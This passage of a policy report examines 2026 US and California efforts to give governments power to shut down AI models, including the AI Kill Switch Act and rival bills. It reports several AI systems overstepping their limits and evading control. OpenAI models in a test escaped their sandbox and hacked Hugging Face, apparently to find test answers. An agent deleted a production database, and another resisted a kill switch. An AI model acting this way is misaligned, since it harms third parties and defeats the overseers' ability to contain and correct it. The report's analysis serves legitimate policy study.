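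Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. On 23 June, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the export statute and IEEPA.

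Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the government a good argument that the case was moot. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Short-lived orders are generally hard for courts to review, because the government can withdraw one before a judge rules and then issue another.

### First Amendment objections

Critics have offered two reasons why the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, might limit an order to shut down a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that earlier courts had treated published computer code as protected speech, and that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In the 1990s the government required licenses to publish encryption source code abroad, and academics sued. In one of those suits, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals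 court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

These precedents would help the publisher of an open-weight model more than they help Anthropic, which did not publish Fable 5's code or weights. An order forbidding Heron's developer to post the model's weights would be much closer to the encryption cases. The government would still point out that people can read source code and learn from it, but do not read a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks.

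A policy analyst raises the other objection in a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, arguing that developing and using AI involves many kinds of expression. A president who disliked a company's politics could call its model dangerous and remove it, and the public would have no way to check the claim. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An administration official did give Axios a neutral reason for singling out the company, which was that no other model reached the level of Mythos.

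A court would probably ask whether the government was restricting a message or a capability. If the government was trying to stop cyberattacks, whatever anyone was saying, the order would only have to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In 2025 the Supreme Court used this kind of test to uphold the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

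The TikTok law had a firmer basis, however, because Congress had debated and passed it, and the government submitted evidence about Chinese access to Americans' data. Commerce would also have trouble showing that its June order restricted no more than necessary. Officials were worried about one type of cybersecurity request, but the order covered every use of the models, including writing a novel or studying for an exam. The government could argue that most people the order barred were foreigners abroad, who have no First Amendment rights, and that Anthropic decided to cut off Americans. Anthropic would answer that it had no other way to comply.

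### Secret criteria

Many critics accepted that the government might sometimes need to stop a model. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration bypassed its own executive order and used the "least answerable instrument it had".

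The main complaint is that nobody outside the government knows the standard for restricting a model. Lutnick published no criteria and no written finding about Fable 5. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed public account of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it. But officials could still have given the evidence to Anthropic, which had to fix the problem.

Cato's commentary goes further and says a company cannot appeal or go to court. This is a little too strong, because Legion did sue, and export regulations allow an internal appeal against many BIS decisions. But such an appeal goes to Kessler, who would have to overrule a letter signed by his boss.

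Without a published standard, a cautious developer will ask for permission before every major release. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Soon afterward, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a request from the government, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate, according to Cato.

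The executive order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework passed without public confirmation that the framework existed. Two days later, five senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use and how a company could challenge a restriction. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that created an unacceptable risk. Fable 5 had been offline for almost three weeks because Anthropic and the government disagreed on that last question.

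### What the Atlantic Council article proposed

The Atlantic Council article recommends that Commerce publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then put them into law. Under this proposal, the criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a fixable bug from an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Technical details could stay classified.

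The article also proposes that CAISI test models and that BIS be allowed to restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. The requirement would have made a difference in June if CAISI really thought Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and it would have to be ready to write such a finding late on a Friday. The article adds that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if anything they disclose can lead to a shutdown.

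Before issuing an emergency order, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

Under the 48-hour rule, those committees would have received a finding on the June order by Sunday evening. Instead, four members of the House were still asking the following Thursday what the evidence was. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. The limit would matter more to a company whose negotiations went badly.

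The requirement of ongoing harm would probably have prevented the order, because nobody had publicly identified an attack that used the jailbreak. Critics of the order will see this as an advantage. But the requirement could also prevent an order when officials learn that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen and nobody has made one yet. A standard that included imminent harm would cover that case, although it would rely more on predictions and officials could more easily apply it too broadly.

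### How quickly it worked, and on whom

The shutdown came about four hours and 40 minutes after the letter arrived and roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. An "is informed" letter is therefore fast enough for many emergencies, whereas a contested withdrawal in the European Union might take months.

The informal demand failed, however. Anthropic kept the models online through hours of calls and a 90-minute ultimatum, and took them down only after receiving a legal order backed by criminal penalties. An attacker with a working jailbreak could still have used Fable 5 for most of Friday evening.

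The episode also shows how an order works when the company complies. Anthropic did so even though it called the order a misunderstanding and disputed the evidence. It controlled access to its models and had not published weights that others could keep running. The Commerce Department could not have switched off Fable 5 itself, so if Anthropic had refused, the department would have had to rely on prosecutors and judges. The statute allows up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation, which would frighten most executives, but a prosecution takes months and a model can keep running in the meantime.

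A purely domestic danger, like the one in the Friday-night case, would be even harder to address. Commerce could send Heron's developer the same letter Anthropic received. If the developer knew its users' nationalities, it could cut off foreign users and lawfully keep serving the American attacker. Otherwise, it would have to switch Heron off for everyone, as Anthropic did, or break the law.

In that second situation officials would stop the attack, but they would be using a rule about foreign access against an American criminal. The developer could tell a judge that the foreign threat was a pretext. If the developer still refused to comply, the government would have to ask the judge to enforce the order, and the judge might first have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

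## The AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026

The June order against Anthropic relied on a rule about foreign access. Six weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill written for AI emergencies, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill, which has not become law, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

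### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's software and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

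*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argued that the incident was more worrying because the model had no bad intentions and was only trying to finish its homework. Lieu contrasted the model with his son, who would come home without milk rather than rob a bank if he were sent with $4 and the milk cost $5.

The incident helped Lieu promote the bill, but it can't be why he wrote it. The posted text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed anything, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. The file is also stamped 25 June, less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but these dates suggest otherwise and may also explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

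### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House draft that Lieu posted defines a "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. cloud price. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others over a network and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

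These tests depend on who operates a model, regardless of who built it. Heron's cloud partner would therefore have its own duties if it earned enough from selling access, and the government could send it a separate order. SB 1047 would have covered the partner's copy only if Heron's developer controlled it.

The bill does not specify when to measure the price of computing power. SB 1047 used prices at the start of training, so a model stayed covered when computing became cheaper. If Heron's training would cost $150 million at today's prices and prices then halved, its developer could argue that the law no longer covered the model, although it would be just as dangerous.

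The revenue test is a bigger problem. Suppose Heron 2 goes on sale in March 2027. It earned nothing in 2026, so if "such technology" means Heron 2 itself, the developer has no duties for it until January 2028, even if Heron earned billions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also reads the test as applying to revenue from the particular system. On this reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5 when Commerce acted against them in June, because neither had earned anything in 2025. It also would not cover a company with four models that each earned $400 million.

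Government lawyers could argue that "such technology" means all of a company's covered systems together. This reading would suit the bill's purpose but fits the wording poorly, because the clause just before it uses the same phrase for the system the company offers to others. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that would run the scheme, might be able to fix the problem when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards. But a company could challenge a rule that dropped a test Congress had written. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting all of a company's revenue.

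### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each company to be able to stop inference, shut the system down, end user access, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar duty.

CISA would have to consider requiring tools for milder responses too. A company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely resembles what O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed in *Deployment Corrections*. Access to an earlier version would matter most to customers such as power companies, which would probably much prefer last year's version of Heron to no service.

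The sponsors describe these milder steps in firmer terms than the bill uses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) states that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems, and Lieu has written that the government would shut a model down only when milder steps would not be enough. But the bill only requires CISA to consider requiring throttling. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary could start with a full shutdown if the incident seemed serious enough.

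CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model but only 90 days for the binding rule, so companies might have to build the capability before they saw any guidance. The bill does not expressly require them to rehearse a shutdown.

### Four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after one of these "covered incidents":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
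- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control. A system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights.

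The bill's definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm, so it could include quite small failures. Lieu describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. Nobody intended the deletion, so on a literal reading it could be a covered incident if the underlying model met the bill's thresholds. An order to shut down the model would be disproportionate. But companies must report covered incidents within 15 days, and a developer with millions of users might have such failures every day.

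The bill's broad wording would help the government in the Friday-night case, even though the attacker directs Heron and so it has not escaped human control in the ordinary sense. Heron's developer did not intend it to attack water systems and presumably trained it to refuse. DHS could therefore argue that Heron was pursuing an unintended goal and disobeying its developer in a setting that involves critical infrastructure. The developer might reply that the attacker was Heron's "operator" and intended the attack, but the bill mentions operators and users separately, and the attacker looks more like a user. DHS would have a better case than the government has under any of the older statutes, and it would not matter whether the attacker was American.

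### Whether the incident must come first

The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a dangerous test result or a credible warning is not enough. Since nobody had publicly identified an attack that used the Fable 5 jailbreak, DHS would have had trouble naming a covered incident in June.

The sponsors nevertheless present the bill as a solution to the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 order. In the same announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a model "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses the words "credible risk" only when describing the milder tools that CISA might require. Heron's developer might have to build tools for responding to a warning, but DHS could not order it to use them until an incident had happened.

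This requirement is less strict than it looks because the broad definitions cover hiding a capability and tampering with monitoring, which a model can do long before it hurts anyone. But if Heron openly gave a user working instructions for making a pathogen, DHS would have to fit this into the definition of loss of control or wait until people died.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident

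None of the four kinds of incident counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and companies would test less if every successful attempt counted as a federal incident.

However, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", and Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the bill. DHS could argue that the breach did not count as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not one. A European Commission official made a similar argument about the EU's AI Act.

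OpenAI could argue that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. The break-in happened during the test but outside the test environment, and it is unclear whether the exclusion depends on the timing or the location.

Even if DHS won that argument, the bill would still cover only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, so it was not offering that model to anyone. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was too new to have earned any revenue in 2025.

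By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models had hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. In a CNBC interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cited unauthorized hacks of this kind as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the exclusion might cover all of them. Congress could solve much of this problem by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment, but it would also have to extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally.

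### How an order would work

Suppose the bill has become law and covers Heron, and the Secretary decides on Friday night to suspend it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 pm | After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred and issues the order |
| As soon as practicable | The developer preserves Heron's weights and operating records, notifies operators and users, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
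| After the confirmation | CISA verifies compliance through an audit, operating records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review |
| Sunday, 9 pm | The developer's last chance to petition for reconsideration, which does not suspend the order |
| The following Friday, 9 pm | The Secretary's deadline for deciding a petition filed at the last moment; no decision counts as a refusal |
| Day 60 | The developer's last chance to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order |

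The Secretary would not have to warn the developer or hear its side before issuing the order. The two officials he consults could not block it. He would have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for this report or for CISA's audit.

The developer could ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order without waiting for the Secretary's answer, since federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's decision while they review it. Unlike export control law, the bill doesn't exempt orders from ordinary judicial review, so judges could presumably set aside an order that was arbitrary or poorly explained. This would give a developer more recourse in court than Anthropic had in June.

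The developer would be worse off if it lost, because the order has no expiry date. If it repaired Heron ten weeks later, the deadlines for a petition and for going to court would both have passed, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting an order and no criteria for deciding when the danger is over. The developer could argue that an order cannot remain "proportionate" after the danger has gone, but it would first have to persuade the official who issued the order. Lieu criticized the June order for lacking defined risk thresholds, and his own bill defines what can trigger an order but not when one should end.

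### The penalties for refusing

A company that violated the bill could owe up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the part on emergency orders. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its annual run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) was more than $47 billion. At about $129 million a day, a $20 million daily fine would take roughly 16 percent of its revenue. If a suspended model brought in more than $20 million a day, a company would lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying the order. For a company that barely met the $500 million revenue test, the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the technology.

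DHS could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so the threat of one would put little immediate pressure on a developer. It could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a developer that defied the resulting court order would be in contempt. But the bill has no criminal penalties, while the export rules behind the June order do.

The bill is weakened further by a clause that excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault that engineers find during a routine check, but the clause's literal wording would also cover a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency. Heron could keep running for four weeks after a shutdown order because of a software bug, and its developer would owe no penalty.

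### Open-weight models

Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them a difficult problem because people can download and change them, and the original company can't fix the copies. He did not rule out making them "part of the alert system" later.

The text contains no explicit exemption for open weights. If Heron's developer published the weights and also sold access to a copy on its own servers, the hosted copy could still be a covered technology. The downloaded copies would be beyond the bill's reach, as they were under SB 1047. CISA would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions.

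### The sponsors' case

Lieu mainly argues that the government had to improvise in June. Commerce used a trade law whose only options were inaction or a worldwide shutdown, and he wrote that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He is right that his bill would be a better tool than an export letter, because it names a responsible official, permits partial measures and lets the company go to court.

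He also compares the bill to product recalls. American regulators can order contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. They can generally act on evidence that a product is dangerous, without waiting for an accident, but Lieu's bill would give DHS no equivalent power.

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The poll shows strong support for that requirement, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters trust DHS to decide when to use the capability.

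### Thierer's objections and the replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave Reason several arguments against the bill. He thinks officials are very unlikely to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill does little to address this concern, because it sets no deadline for deciding whether an incident has occurred.

Thierer also argues that a mandate could make companies less careful. Once the government sets a minimum standard, he says, companies aim only to meet it and stop competing to be safer than each other, which produces "a sort of false baseline of safety". Governor Newsom feared that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security, whereas Thierer is worried about a mandate's effect on companies.

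With no federal mandate in place, several leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, partly because of competition. This is evidence against his assumption that companies compete on safety when there is no rule. A legal minimum would at least stop companies from lowering their standards below it.

Thierer's better point is that a developer could satisfy CISA with a shutdown mechanism that works in a demonstration, and never find out whether it works when millions of people are using the model. Customers can't easily tell a good mechanism from a bad one, so they would not reward a developer for building a better one. CISA could reduce this risk by requiring regular drills and by raising the standard in its annual rules.

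Thierer also thinks the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage, since it would not govern Chinese systems. Reason compares AI to commercial drones, where years of American approvals and paperwork helped China dominate the market. The comparison is weak because the bill does not require approval before a release. Lieu told CNBC that companies could build their models however they liked, and compared the bill to car crash testing, though the bill requires no safety test. The main competitive risk is that a hospital might choose a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off over an American model that DHS can suspend indefinitely.

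Thierer's last concern is abuse. He considers a government-mandated kill switch over any communications technology extraordinarily dangerous in the wrong hands. Reason notes that an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly over free speech concerns. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary would need a covered incident to issue an order, and a court could review the decision. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official could probably find a pretext, and because the order would have no expiry date, he would never have to justify it again.

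Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates objects to the whole debate. He thinks that models cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). If he is right, companies could meet the shutdown duty cheaply. The government would still need an emergency power, because a company that can stop its model may still refuse to. But DHS would need good monitoring to know when to issue an order, and the bill relies mostly on companies to report their own incidents.

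### The bill's status

As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. The bill has some Republican support besides Moran's. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky backed a kill-switch requirement in October.

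In November, House Republicans introduced four narrower bills that the Homeland Security Committee promoted, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would help federal agencies monitor AI agents on their own networks and shut them off. Another would bring AI specialists into CISA, which suggests the agency lacks some of the expertise it would need to run Lieu's scheme. None of the four, as described, would let DHS order a company to stop a model. The Senate blocked a separate kill-switch bill in September.

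If Congress does not pass H.R. 9917 by 3 January, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill among those he plans to push. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

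President Trump could still veto the bill. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. On the latest count, if every Democrat supported the bill and every member voted, Lieu would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

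## Competing proposals on who may order a shutdown, September to December 2026

Representative Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. In the autumn of 2026, rival proposals would have given that decision to California officials, the Secretary of Commerce or a federal judge. None of them is law. They differ mainly on whether an official may shut down a model and defend the decision afterwards, or must convince a judge first.

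### California returns to the kill switch

In September 2026, Governor Newsom told California's Government Operations Agency and Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by 16 November. He asked how the state could require a kill switch and outside safety evaluators, and make companies report more loss-of-control incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported that some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. Senator Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

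*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it in Washington two days later. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The report goes further than SB 1047, which would not have let any state official order a shutdown. A separate ballot initiative, 25-0034A1, would have let a new state commission issue emergency orders.

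Under the report's first proposal, each large developer would work with its cloud providers to write a "risk-containment protocol" covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This planning would help shut down a copy of Heron that a partner runs under contract. SB 1047 would have required the partner to be able to cut off certain customers, but not to plan a shutdown of Heron with its developer.

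Independent technical bodies would regularly test the protocols, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This is one of the report's more useful additions, because neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act expressly requires a company to rehearse a shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually. A company with only a written plan might not discover such a problem until an emergency.

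### When California could step in

The developer would have to act first. The state could order a shutdown only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat, such as a danger to life or a major cyberattack, that the company did not contain. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as one for cases in which a company refuses to act. Al Bayan also includes cases in which the company is unable to act. If a company cannot stop its own model, an order would do little unless it also bound someone who could, such as the cloud provider.

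An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court considered the company's challenge. The report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort, so officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that contained the danger. If disabling Heron's agents were enough, officials should leave ordinary chat running. After lifting the order, the state would investigate what had happened.

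A useful order would probably have to apply outside California. Blocking only Californian users would not stop somebody in Nevada from using Heron to attack Los Angeles, so the state would want the developer to stop answering requests everywhere. The developer might reply that the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business in other states. That argument would be stronger if the attacker, the victims and the servers were all outside California. The report also concedes that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, so California, like anyone else, would have trouble shutting down downloaded copies.

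The report would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Such a cap could apply to a kind of research rather than to one dangerous model. For example, officials could limit the computing power Heron's developer gives to agents working on Heron 2, while customers kept using Heron. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development so that the state could check compliance.

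Several other recommendations would give officials more information before they decide on a shutdown. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment. Newsom had already signed two laws on evaluators and auditors in 2026, but neither requires companies to use them.

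Evaluators may be reluctant to report a company that hires them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself and have the power to revoke the licenses of those who are not independent enough.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's 2025 expert report and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation. CalMatters quotes no comment from him on the shutdown power.

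### Anthropic's draft would require a judge

Shortly before the November election, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, among a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop a model (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*).

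Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California's SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). SB 53's list is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. On this description, a judge could stop Heron for helping somebody make anthrax but perhaps not for helping somebody make nerve gas, a distinction that is hard to justify.

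Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review the largest developers. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest but not the pressure that Saurous described, because an evaluator that often raises alarms may not be hired again.

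The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* That would include the Secretary of Homeland Security, so Congress could not pass the draft alongside the AI Kill Switch Act without changing one of them. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

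### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Some critics of the draft argued that it would make Commerce prove too much before a judge could act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public statement that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can when a workplace or chemical hazard is urgent.

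In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this comparison. A dangerous factory can kill its workers, but he thinks a frontier model could cause an irreversible catastrophe or loss of human control. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue about it later. He adds that they can already do this in practice, and did so with Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies.

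Mowshowitz also points out that the workplace procedure is faster than it sounds. The Labor Department can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer. A judge who hears only the government's side, at short notice, provides only a limited check. If Anthropic's draft also allowed requests without notice, its approach might take only a few hours longer than a direct order from Commerce. Much would then depend on how strong the government's evidence had to be.

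Mowshowitz's argument about evidence is harder to answer. An evaluator the company chose would probably be the government's main source of information from inside the company. Cimino describes Commerce's request to the court as "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". If the police discovered the danger before any evaluator did, Commerce might have to find an evaluator at night and get an assessment before going to the judge. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks an evaluator who is likely to be lenient.

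The harm thresholds also drew criticism. Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered anything, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. This seems too strong. The judge's power would depend on the risk of such harm, not on whether it had already happened, and Cimino says the draft would require a company to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. But it would be difficult to prove that a small break-in could soon have become a billion-dollar one. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

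He also promised to reword the clause on state laws to clarify that states could regulate "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". California could then presumably require tested containment protocols even if Congress passed the draft. It is less clear whether California officials could also issue emergency orders, because requiring a company to have a stop mechanism differs from ordering it to use one.

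Mowshowitz does credit the draft with one large improvement, letting a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. He thinks this power would have been politically impossible before the Hugging Face incident, in which one of the models was unreleased. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers only systems that a company offers to others.

### Commerce acts first under the FRONTIER Act

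The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses similar harm thresholds, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an order without going to court and covers more companies than Lieu's bill. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the emergency power applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the bill's computing threshold. The company's revenue doesn't matter, so the Secretary could stop Heron 2 before it had earned anything.

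Only developers with gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would have to retain an outside evaluator. The evaluator would have access to unredacted materials at any time and, as in Anthropic's draft, would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours. For smaller developers, the Secretary would depend more on incident reports, intelligence agencies and the company's own honesty.

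A developer that disobeyed an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. That is half the maximum in Lieu's bill, but a willful violation would also be a crime. Appeals would go to the federal courts in Washington after the administrative hearing. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

The July version also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill therefore conflicts with this one too, at least when Homeland Security acts because of such a risk. But the clause might not prevent another order like the one against Fable 5. Commerce justified that order by the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, so it could claim that a similar order rests on different grounds. Anthropic's draft may leave the same gap, because Cimino says it would not replace export controls.

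The sponsors have since started to change the bill. In July they promoted it as a way to avoid a different set of rules in every state. Representative Scott Peters praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The July version would have stopped states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It did not list emergency shutdowns, so California could have argued that the bill would still allow its proposed shutdown power.

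Targeted News Service reported that Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes the new version as a federal floor for state laws, which would let states adopt stricter rules. The bill would also create an Office of AI Security, give evaluators embedded access to companies, and penalize near misses. Companies would have to report more incidents, including deception by a model and incidents involving critical infrastructure. These changes could make the emergency power more useful by alerting the Secretary to dangers he might otherwise not hear about.

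### The SAFE AI Act outline

The same day, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency from frontier developers, and give the government targeted emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs said the proposal would set a minimum standard that state laws could exceed.

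Bureau of AI argues that neither this phrase nor California's word "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough. A phrase like "serious and immediate" lets officials respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, such as a model that helps with nerve gas, but it also lets them call a minor jailbreak an emergency. A bill could reduce that problem by requiring written findings and giving examples of sufficient evidence, without limiting officials to a fixed list.

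The Senate may take another approach. The News International reports that Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks.

### The White House prefers a voluntary accord

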